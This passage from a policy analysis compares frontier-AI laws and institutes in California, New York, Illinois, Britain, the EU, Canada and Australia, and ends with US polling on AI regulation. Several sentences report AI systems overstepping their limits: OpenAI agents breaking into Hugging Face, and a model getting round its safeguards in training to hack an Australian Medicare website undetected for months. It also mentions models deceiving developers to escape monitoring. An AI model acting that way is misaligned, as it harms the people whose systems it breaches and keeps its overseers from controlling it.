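| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who could update the definition of a covered developer or model | A state agency, with the new board's approval | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The mid-2025 version of the bill delayed audits until 2030 to let a small auditing industry grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

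SB 53 addresses only part of the veto message. It is less prescriptive, and officials must review its definitions every year. But it still covers models based on the computing power used to train them, and its revenue threshold exempts even more small developers from the main duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, in which the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so his complaint about size was probably not what led him to veto SB 1047.

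The duties that survived still have some force, because California, like Illinois, can fine a developer for breaking its own plan. But a company takes a larger legal risk by committing to a specific test than by promising "appropriate" tests. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Someone therefore has to judge whether the plan is good, and SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to do this.

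### How audits came back

Illinois restored some of what California had removed, including SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the yearly audit. The deadline matches New York's and is much shorter than California's, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a summary. This makes it harder for the developer to ignore an inconvenient promise, but the developer still chooses most of what it promises.

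California legislators have repeatedly put audit provisions into AI bills and then taken them out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several examples, including bills on chatbots and health care. The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could conduct an audit, or by what standards. It quoted a letter from business groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent".

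SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to fix this, but neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Fathom sponsored the law, which resembles a cautious version of Dean Ball's private governance scheme. But developers get no protection from lawsuits in return for being audited. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as proof that a developer took enough care.

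SB 813 also became weaker before it was enacted. The July version would have created a commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, transport, finance and every other field that uses AI. The enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no commission and explicitly lets developers operate without an audit. The Senate passed an earlier version 31–7 and the final one 37–0.

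The mandate in AB 1405 applies to auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. An earlier version would have started two years sooner and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit, but the ban ends when the audit does, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors who hope to work for the company later therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

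Business groups had complained that there was no framework for auditors. When California created one, the trade association BSA said the state was acting before the necessary standards existed, MLex (2026) reported. BSA would rather wait for national and international bodies, which is a reasonable way to avoid conflicting rules. But auditors have little reason to develop their methods before anyone has to hire them. Illinois may prompt them to start, since its audits begin a year before California's register has to open.

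### A public computer without a budget

SB 53 also planned CalCompute, a publicly owned computer cluster for researchers and start-ups that can't afford to rent enough computing power. It would ideally be at the University of California. Some of its users might study safety, though the law gives the cluster the broader purpose of research that benefits the public. Wiener had included the same idea in SB 1047.

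A state can combine a mandate and public investment in one bill, which helps to build a coalition. The University of California supported SB 53 and could end up running CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in the bill. Supporters also promoted CalCompute as a benefit to start-ups, while opponents warned that the bill's safety duties would burden those companies.

SB 53 gave CalCompute no money. It provides for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law, including the deadline, takes effect only once the legislature appropriates the funds. The responsible agency estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. Nobody had estimated the cost of building and running the cluster, which was one of the questions the consortium was supposed to answer.

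California, like Congress, was more willing to approve research than to pay for it. Its mandate on developers took effect on 1 January 2026, before the computers were available.

### Why these states?

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, which helped them avoid the deadlocks of Washington. But Democrats also controlled California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and most other states under Democratic control passed no frontier law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes Illinois's bill as broadly bipartisan, and the bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to AnIntent, a website that cites NBC News.

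The lack of a Senate filibuster doesn't explain much either. SB 53 needed 21 of the 40 votes in California's Senate, but it received 29, enough to meet a 60 percent requirement. Lau and colleagues report that six more states came under full Democratic control in the November 2026 elections. If party control is the main cause, several of them should pass frontier AI laws in 2027.

Posner's theory predicts that states will regulate because they can't afford research. A mandate is certainly cheap for a state. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff, and told the legislature that it couldn't enforce the law without extra funding. The register of auditors looked more expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million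 a year for an earlier version of the law, and the enacted law charges auditors fees.

But California's budget exceeds $300 billion, so it could easily have afforded a safety institute as large as CAISI. A better explanation may be that safety research mostly benefits people outside the state that funds it. If Illinois taxpayers paid for a breakthrough in alignment, the whole world could use it. An Illinois mandate also protects people in other states, but developers bear its costs, and most of them are based outside Illinois.

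**Ambitious legislators.** Wilson's policy entrepreneurs are easy to find among the sponsors of state bills. Wiener returned with a new bill just over three months after the veto, and he has since won a seat in Congress. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, also ran for Congress. Legislators like these help explain why a bill comes back after a defeat, but not why it passes, because legislators in other states have also taken up the issue and failed. The sponsor of Utah's frontier bill, for example, faced opposition from a president of his own party.

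Illinois modelled its law largely on those of California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Copying saves a legislature work and weakens the usual objection about cost, because a developer that already publishes a safety plan for California can reuse most of it. This may explain part of the lopsided vote in Illinois, where only the audit was really new, but it can't explain why California acted first.

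**Ambitious governors.** Newsom and Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker are both possible presidential candidates, and either could campaign on a law that fills a gap left by Washington. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presents the law as a model for the nation and blames the federal government for failing to act. But Newsom was presumably just as ambitious when he vetoed SB 1047. A governor who wants to run for president has reason both to please worried voters and to avoid alarming rich technology companies, so ambition may explain why Newsom wanted to sign some AI law, but not why he signed SB 53 rather than SB 1047.

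Newsom's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California, which gives the industry unusual influence there. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that SB 53 could push AI development to other states or abroad. Illinois has far fewer frontier AI jobs to lose, and it passed the strictest of the three laws. This fits the theory that the threat to leave weakens regulation, although three states are a small sample.

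A developer that carried out a threat to move to Texas but still sold its models in California could probably not escape SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing it uses, not by where it has its head office. But the developer would take its jobs and taxes with it, which might be enough to worry a governor.

Comparing California in September 2024 with California in September 2025 helps narrow down these explanations. The governor, the party in control, the bill's author and the local industry stayed the same, but Newsom's decision changed. The main differences were a milder bill, an expert report that gave him some protection from blame, and a new federal administration that was less interested in AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored the second bill to win Newsom's support.

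### Did developers have to agree first?

One common view is that a state can pass a mandate only when it is mild enough for the largest developers to accept. New York fits this account. Its legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $30 million for later ones. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to SB 53.

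| Bill | Some of its supporters | Some of its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | AI safety groups, and Anthropic with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
| SB 53 | Encode and the Secure AI Project (both safety groups), trade unions, Anthropic | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet |
| RAISE Act | AI safety groups, and OpenAI and Anthropic by the time Hochul signed it | a16z |
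| SB 315 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Five state senators, in the final vote |
| SB 813 | Fathom, OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet, BSA |
| AB 1405 | Omidyar Network, OpenAI, Anthropic | BSA |

SB 53's supporters argued that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The legislature found that the major developers already published safety plans, though not consistently. On this evidence, the law mostly made lagging companies match what the leaders already did, and made it harder for the leaders to do less.

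SB 53 passed despite OpenAI's lobbying. If the company's later support counts as acceptance, no law could disprove the theory, because companies often come to accept laws they failed to stop. The fair test is what each company wanted before the vote, and by that test SB 53 counts against the strict version of the theory, in which all the big developers have to agree. A looser version still fits the evidence, since every frontier mandate so far had the support of at least one large developer and left developers free to release their models. Such support isn't enough by itself, because SB 1047 failed despite Anthropic's qualified approval.

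Developers also become willing to accept stricter rules over time. An audit requirement was too strict to pass in California in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic both backed one in Illinois less than a year later. By then their models could do more damage, and both companies wanted a national standard, which state laws might help bring about. A mild first law may also have made the second easier to accept, because the developers had already written the plans that auditors would check.

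### Can a mild law become stricter?

Supporters of disclosure laws reply that a weak mandate is worth having because, if developers must report incidents, legislators can learn which precautions fail and then require better ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a wider shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them prove that their precautions work.

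So far, the rules have become stricter from one state to the next rather than within a single state. California hasn't added an audit duty to SB 53, but Illinois has adopted one, and other states are preparing. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, according to DLA Piper (2026), and Connecticut has a pilot programme. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". None of these states seems to have waited for California's incident reports, so imitation and alarm about new models have probably influenced them more than evidence from California's law.

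The quality of the evidence depends on what developers have to report, and SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

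By that definition, California may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the law's sense. A law meant to collect early warnings could therefore have missed the clearest one of its first year. This helps explain OpenAI's request for a broader duty to monitor training and testing.

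No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public. California's attorney general has to sue to collect one, so a fine would be hard to hide, though a warning letter or private settlement might go unnoticed. The New York and Illinois laws can't have produced any penalties by December 2026, because they take effect in January 2027. Employees can also enforce part of the California law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that workers who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue without waiting for the attorney general.

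From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Officials may pass individual reports to legislators, who could use them to rewrite the law. Outside researchers will see only the summaries, because the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

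## Why did Britain fund an institute while the European Union passed a law?

California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier developers without first building institutes to test their models. Britain has the best-funded testing institute of its kind, but by December 2026 it had still not passed the law on frontier models that the governing Labour Party had promised before the 2024 election. The European Union, which deals with the same American companies, passed a law with heavy fines but spent comparatively little on safety research.

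### The bill that never came

In its manifesto of June 2024, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party then won a majority of more than 170 seats, so it could have passed almost any bill. In July the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the session, that it would look for suitable legislation, but its list of bills didn't include one on AI.

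In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The following February the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. By June 2025 they had put it off for at least another year, and wanted to settle a dispute about copyright in the same bill.

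In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed more laws of its own. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

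If Britain waited for the compact, its bill would arrive more than three years after the manifesto. It could take even longer, because the United States belongs to the G20 and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press reports. Burnham admitted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

Parliament has been less patient. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. On 18 November, a committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs had listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release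 nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### What AISI's money covers

AISI's budget was £66 million for a single year and is £240 million in total for the next four, according to the official plan published in October 2025 by DSIT, the science ministry at the time (DSIT, 2025). News reports often give the budget as £66 million a year. Mint, for example, mentions that figure alongside a £240 million grant, as if they were separate.

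| Amount | Period | Official purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | 2025/26 | AISI's budget for the year |
| £240 million, or £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | To "maintain current operations" |
| A further £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |

The £240 million came from the government's Spending Review of June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It meant a cut of 9 percent from one year to the next, and a deeper one after inflation, although it sounded like an expansion. It was about 0.4 percent of DSIT's research budget for those years. DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes that underperformed. The government has since abolished DSIT.

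The extra £120 million is from the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it, although it allocates £23 million to a new AI Economics Institute over three years. If AISI receives the full £120 million by 2030, its four-year total will rise by half, to £360 million. If the money is spread evenly over three years from 2027/28, AISI will have £100 million a year.

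Neither document says how much of this money AISI will give to outside researchers. Its main grant scheme, the Alignment Project, had about £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI had given £5.6 million of that and other donors had given some of the rest, so British public money made up at most about £21 million. Even if all of that came from AISI's budgets for 2025/26 and 2026/27, it would be only a sixth of their total. AISI presumably spends most of its money on its own staff, tests and computing.

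Britain's decision to fund a central institute fits poorly with the prediction, drawn from Lowi, that governments more readily fund grants spread over many districts. The rest of the Budget package fits the prediction better. The Treasury promised benefits "in every postcode", and the package included chip design in Edinburgh, a cyber centre in Manchester and £30 million for mayors to spend on local partnerships.

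AISI's funding increase had support from industry. techUK, which represents British technology companies, says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, and calls the result "a welcome win". American companies likewise mostly welcome public testing because it costs them little.

But techUK's request may not have made much difference. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced the money two days after organisations around the world shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. That gave ministers their own reason to spend more on AI security. techUK also asked for tax relief and help for small companies, and didn't get them.

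### A cyber bill does some of the work

Britain does have one bill that touches on frontier AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government announced in July 2024 and introduced on 12 November 2025. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that the bill would extend existing security rules to data centres and IT suppliers, make companies report significant incidents within 24 hours, and base the largest fines on a company's turnover. The original version was meant to protect essential services from attack, regardless of who or what was behind it.

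After the summer's incidents, ministers began to add AI to it. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments to deal with loss of control of AI systems, which would include ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said.

In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government was only considering incident reporting, which might apply only to operators of essential services that had been attacked, and not to the company whose model carried out the attack.

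A week later the government tabled an amendment that partly answers her, though people who have read it disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. If a power company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" and fall under the bill. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

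Both articles are opinion pieces. Smith worries about regulation driving models away from Britain, while Miller, whose company works on AI security, would like the bill to do more. The two descriptions could both be right if an incident has to happen before ministers can use the wider powers. The details will depend on later regulations, which the government has promised to discuss with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Polo's complaint about developers' duties still mostly holds, because the amendment lets ministers impose some duties later but doesn't require developers to do anything now.

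The government has resisted stronger versions. It opposed a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It also rejected a single regulator. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

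MPs debated the bill in late November, and on 30 November the government still planned to pass it, with one more amendment to come, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. Britain had therefore funded investigators before it required developers to report incidents to them.

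### Governing without much money

In works such as *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (1994), the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that the European Union produces so many rules because an ambitious body with little money and wide legal powers tends to regulate. The EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its members' combined national income, and farming and poorer regions absorb much of it. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, can't raise a tax to pay for a new programme. But it can propose rules for the whole single market, and companies and national governments bear most of the cost of following them.

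This incentive can be strong, because the budget that limits the Commission's grants hardly limits the rules it can make. Suppose the Commission has €10 million a year for AI safety. If it gives the money to universities, it gets €10 million of research. If it hires officials to enforce a law that makes ten developers spend €20 million each, it gets €200 million of safety work.

This resembles Posner's theory of regulation as a hidden tax, except that Posner's legislators could have raised a tax and preferred not to. Majone also explained why companies and governments let the Commission regulate. Large companies would rather follow one European rule than 27 national ones, and governments don't always trust each other to enforce a rule against domestic companies. The AI Act fits this explanation quite well, since national authorities police most uses of AI, but the Commission alone supervises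 the developers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

The theory works less well for research, because the EU does pay for research. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, has about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. Britain takes part too, and DSIT planned to spend £2.1 billion on EU programmes in 2026/27, 35 times AISI's planned budget for that year. In February 2025 the Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres. A European AISI would cost a tiny fraction of Horizon Europe's budget or the gigafactory fund. Majone's theory can explain why the EU found it easy to regulate, but a shortage of money doesn't explain why it didn't also fund a large testing institute.

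### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices. Legislators added duties for providers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Act became law in August 2024.

Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two of these. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has to do much more:

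- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American state laws, and companies with low revenue are not exempt. The code of practice describes one way of meeting these duties, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to obey the law. Most of the large developers have signed, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

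Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The hypothetical developer from earlier would pay $50 million for its safeguard and avoid $10 million in expected losses, a net cost of $40 million. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine would have to exceed $80 million to make the developer comply, which is far below the $600 million maximum.

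The Commission may impose fines well below the high maximum, and its powers are too new to show how it will use them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The law applies to models that developers put on the European market, so it may do little about a dangerous system that a company uses only inside its own offices in California.

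The 2026 amendment, which companies had lobbied for, did not change this part of the Act. The National Law Review lists the new dates for the rest.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
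| Duties for high-risk AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The EU has postponed rules for thousands of ordinary businesses while keeping them for a few frontier developers. That is close to what Labour's manifesto promised in Britain.

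### What Brussels spends on safety research

The EU has no single budget line to compare with AISI's. Horizon Europe pays for research on "trustworthy" AI, but this ranges from privacy to explaining a bank's lending decisions, and only some of it would help control a frontier model. A fair comparison would include only that part, because counting all of it would make the EU's spending look far larger than AISI's.

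The AI Office's purchases are a better comparison, because their purpose is close to AISI's. In July 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. That is roughly £8 million, or about an eighth of what AISI spends in a year. It excludes the salaries of the office's technical staff. But on this evidence Britain spends much more than the EU on public testing of frontier models, although its economy is about a fifth as large.

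The EU therefore has legal powers that AISI lacks, but it could use AISI's expertise, because an inspector who can demand any model still needs to know what to look for. The Commission may hire outside experts, though they are scarce.

### Two tests: Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia are useful because both proposed mandates and both ended up with institutes.

| Government | Proposed duties on general-purpose AI | What happened to them | Public institute |
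|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Added in 2023 to a bill of April 2021 | Became law in August 2024 | None separate from the regulator |
| Britain | Promised in June 2024 | No bill by December 2026 | AISI, since November 2023: £60 million a year, plus £120 million |
| Canada | Added in November 2023 to plans for a bill of June 2022 | Lapsed on 6 January 2025 | Launched in November 2024: C$50 million over five years |
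| Australia | Proposed in September 2024 | Dropped in December 2025 | Announced in November 2025: A$29.9 million |

Canada's proposed AI law never passed. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, and in November 2023 the minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose ones. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. It lapsed because unfinished government bills do not survive the end of a session.

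The government wanted both the bill and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It had launched the institute eight weeks before the bill died, so it didn't fund the institute as a replacement. The bill's loss was mostly an accident of timing, because it still needed several more votes, while the institute already had its money. The government made a deliberate choice after the election of April 2025, when the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it wouldn't simply bring the old Act back and would put less emphasis on regulation.

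**Australia** is a clearer case of a government changing its mind. In September 2024 it proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", including testing and record-keeping, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Ed Husic, the minister responsible, left the government after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws were enough. In late November ministers announced the AI Safety Institute. The National AI Plan, published a week later on 2 December, left out the guardrails and relied on existing laws.

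The Medicare breach has since tested this position. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, AFP reports. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the agent's activity in the Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose. It isn't clear yet that the breach has changed Australian policy. A bill requiring developers to report such incidents would count as a change, unlike criticism of OpenAI or more money for the institute.

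### Why did they go different ways?

A lack of legal power doesn't explain Britain's choice. A British government with a large majority can pass a law much more easily than the EU, which needs the agreement of its Parliament and most of its member governments. Canada's government had no majority in 2024, which may have slowed C-27, but Labour had a large one. Majone's theory explains why the EU prefers rules, but not why a government with both money and legal power would use only the money.

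Another common explanation is that Britain has no frontier developer of its own, or at least none that isn't American-owned, though a government with no national champion to protect might instead regulate more freely, as Illinois did. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding duties on the most general models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would compete with the Americans, and this seems to have made them keener on weak rules. By that logic Britain should have found it easier to regulate than France.

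But a country without its own models also depends on other countries' models. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) quotes the trade body UKAI's warning that Britain risks "becoming a vassal state" because it relies on foreign technology. The government is partly responsible for this dependence. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than the Budget gave AISI. Ministers may be reluctant to threaten companies that are giving them so much. AISI's brief loss of access to new models in September also showed that Washington could quickly interrupt its work.

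A safety law is more likely to drive developers out of Britain than out of the EU, because Britain's market is smaller. If complying with such a law cost a developer £50 million a year in either market, and the developer made a profit of £30 million in Britain and £200 million in the EU, it would leave Britain but stay in the EU. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Rules therefore seem to delay or prevent some releases, but the EU's extra rules seem to account for only a small part of the effect, since Britain has most of the same delays without an AI Act.

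Britain's small market explains why it might not want to regulate first, or go further than everyone else, but not why it hasn't followed a European law that has applied to the same companies since August 2025. Britain could copy that law, much as Illinois copied the laws of California and New York. A developer that already tests its models and reports incidents for the Commission could send the same documents to the British government for very little extra money.

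*Guardrails for growth* notes another difficulty, which is that most of the developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. This isn't much of an obstacle either, because the EU faces the same problem and deals with it by regulating whoever sells a model in Europe. A British law of this kind couldn't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but neither can a European one.

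**Pressure from Washington** fits the dates better, but not all of them. Labour left the bill out of its plans in July 2024, six months before Trump took office, and Kyle was still promising it in November, the day after Trump's election. The serious delays began in February 2025. The United States also had ways to apply pressure. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier. But that dispute was about trade more broadly, and there is no good evidence that an AI bill was part of it. Canada's bill died two weeks before the inauguration, so American pressure can't have killed it, although it might help explain why nobody revived it. In Australia, the Productivity Commission's advice is enough to explain the decision.

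The EU also came under American pressure, but it kept its duties on frontier developers. The main difference is that the AI Act was already law by January 2025, and weakening it would have required a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member governments. The other three governments had no such law to repeal, so they could satisfy Washington, or their own technology companies, by not passing one.

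The EU had an advantage because it started early. Its legislature was halfway through a broad AI bill when ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous, so legislators could add a chapter on them. In Britain, Labour inherited an institute but no bill when it came to power. The previous government had founded the institute in November 2023 while arguing against a rush to regulate. The EU and Labour each built on what they had. An early start wasn't enough in Canada, which also had a broad bill ready to extend but lacked the votes and the time to pass it.

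Early timing and American pressure together probably explain more than either does alone, but four governments are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. A federal mandate in the United States would make that easier. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, Britain could impose similar duties without annoying Washington or adding much to companies' costs. If the British government still preferred to ask for cooperation, American pressure would no longer be a good explanation.

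## How do public opinion, incidents and elections change the choice?

Whether Congress passes a federal mandate depends partly on what its members think voters want. Most Americans favoured more regulation of AI in 2025, but few cared enough for it to affect their vote. In 2026 support for regulation rose slightly, while the issue's influence on how people vote grew a great deal.

### What kind of regulation do voters want?

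In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Among Democrats, 74 percent wanted more, as did 61 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology.

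Navigator is a project led by Democratic polling firms, but other pollsters have found similar results. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May for Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), and 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, 68 percent of 1,320 people interviewed in June and July thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

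Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. In December 2025 they split almost evenly between the tech industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. When Navigator Research let people choose three bodies they trusted, 48 percent chose independent experts outside both government and industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. The independent experts sound more like Illinois's auditors than like CAISI, although voters might trust the auditors less if they knew that developers choose and pay them.

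No published poll seems to ask about mandates and research funding side by side, and support for "regulation" doesn't show which of the two people prefer. Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80 percent of respondents nationally favoured a new federal agency that would look out for problems, define best practices, recommend policies and enforce regulation. Someone who wanted only the first three jobs, which CAISI could do without new powers, might still have said yes. The survey also found 78 percent support for compulsory government tests, but of programs that make decisions about matters such as hiring and insurance claims, not of frontier models.

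Pollsters should describe an audit law and a research budget, explain who pays for each, and ask people whether they support each one and which the government should do first. If both are popular, only the answer about which to do first would help a legislator who has time for one bill. Pollsters should also ask whether people would vote against a representative who opposed their choice.

### From 4 percent to 56 percent

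Pollsters get very different measures of how important an issue is to voters because they ask different questions. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked for the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country. Navigator Research, whose first figure for AI appears in *2025 Wrapped* (2025), asks people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters could call any or all of 16 issues very important.

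KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, on what the next Congress should make a high priority. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities* gives the poll's dates and sample. NBC asked voters in its exit poll how much each of five issues had mattered to their choice, and Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) lists the answers.

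| Poll | When and whom | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | July 2026, voters | The biggest or second biggest issue | 4% |
| Navigator Research | 4–8 December 2025, 1,000 registered voters | Among the five most important issues | 7% |
| Navigator Research | Early October 2026, about 1,000 registered voters | Among the five most important issues | 21% |
| AP-NORC | 8–12 October 2026, 1,119 adults (result for registered voters) | New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% |
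| Pew Research Center | Published 8 October 2026, registered voters | "Very important" to their vote | 44% |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026, 79,668 voters | "AI & data centers" a crucial or major factor | 56% |

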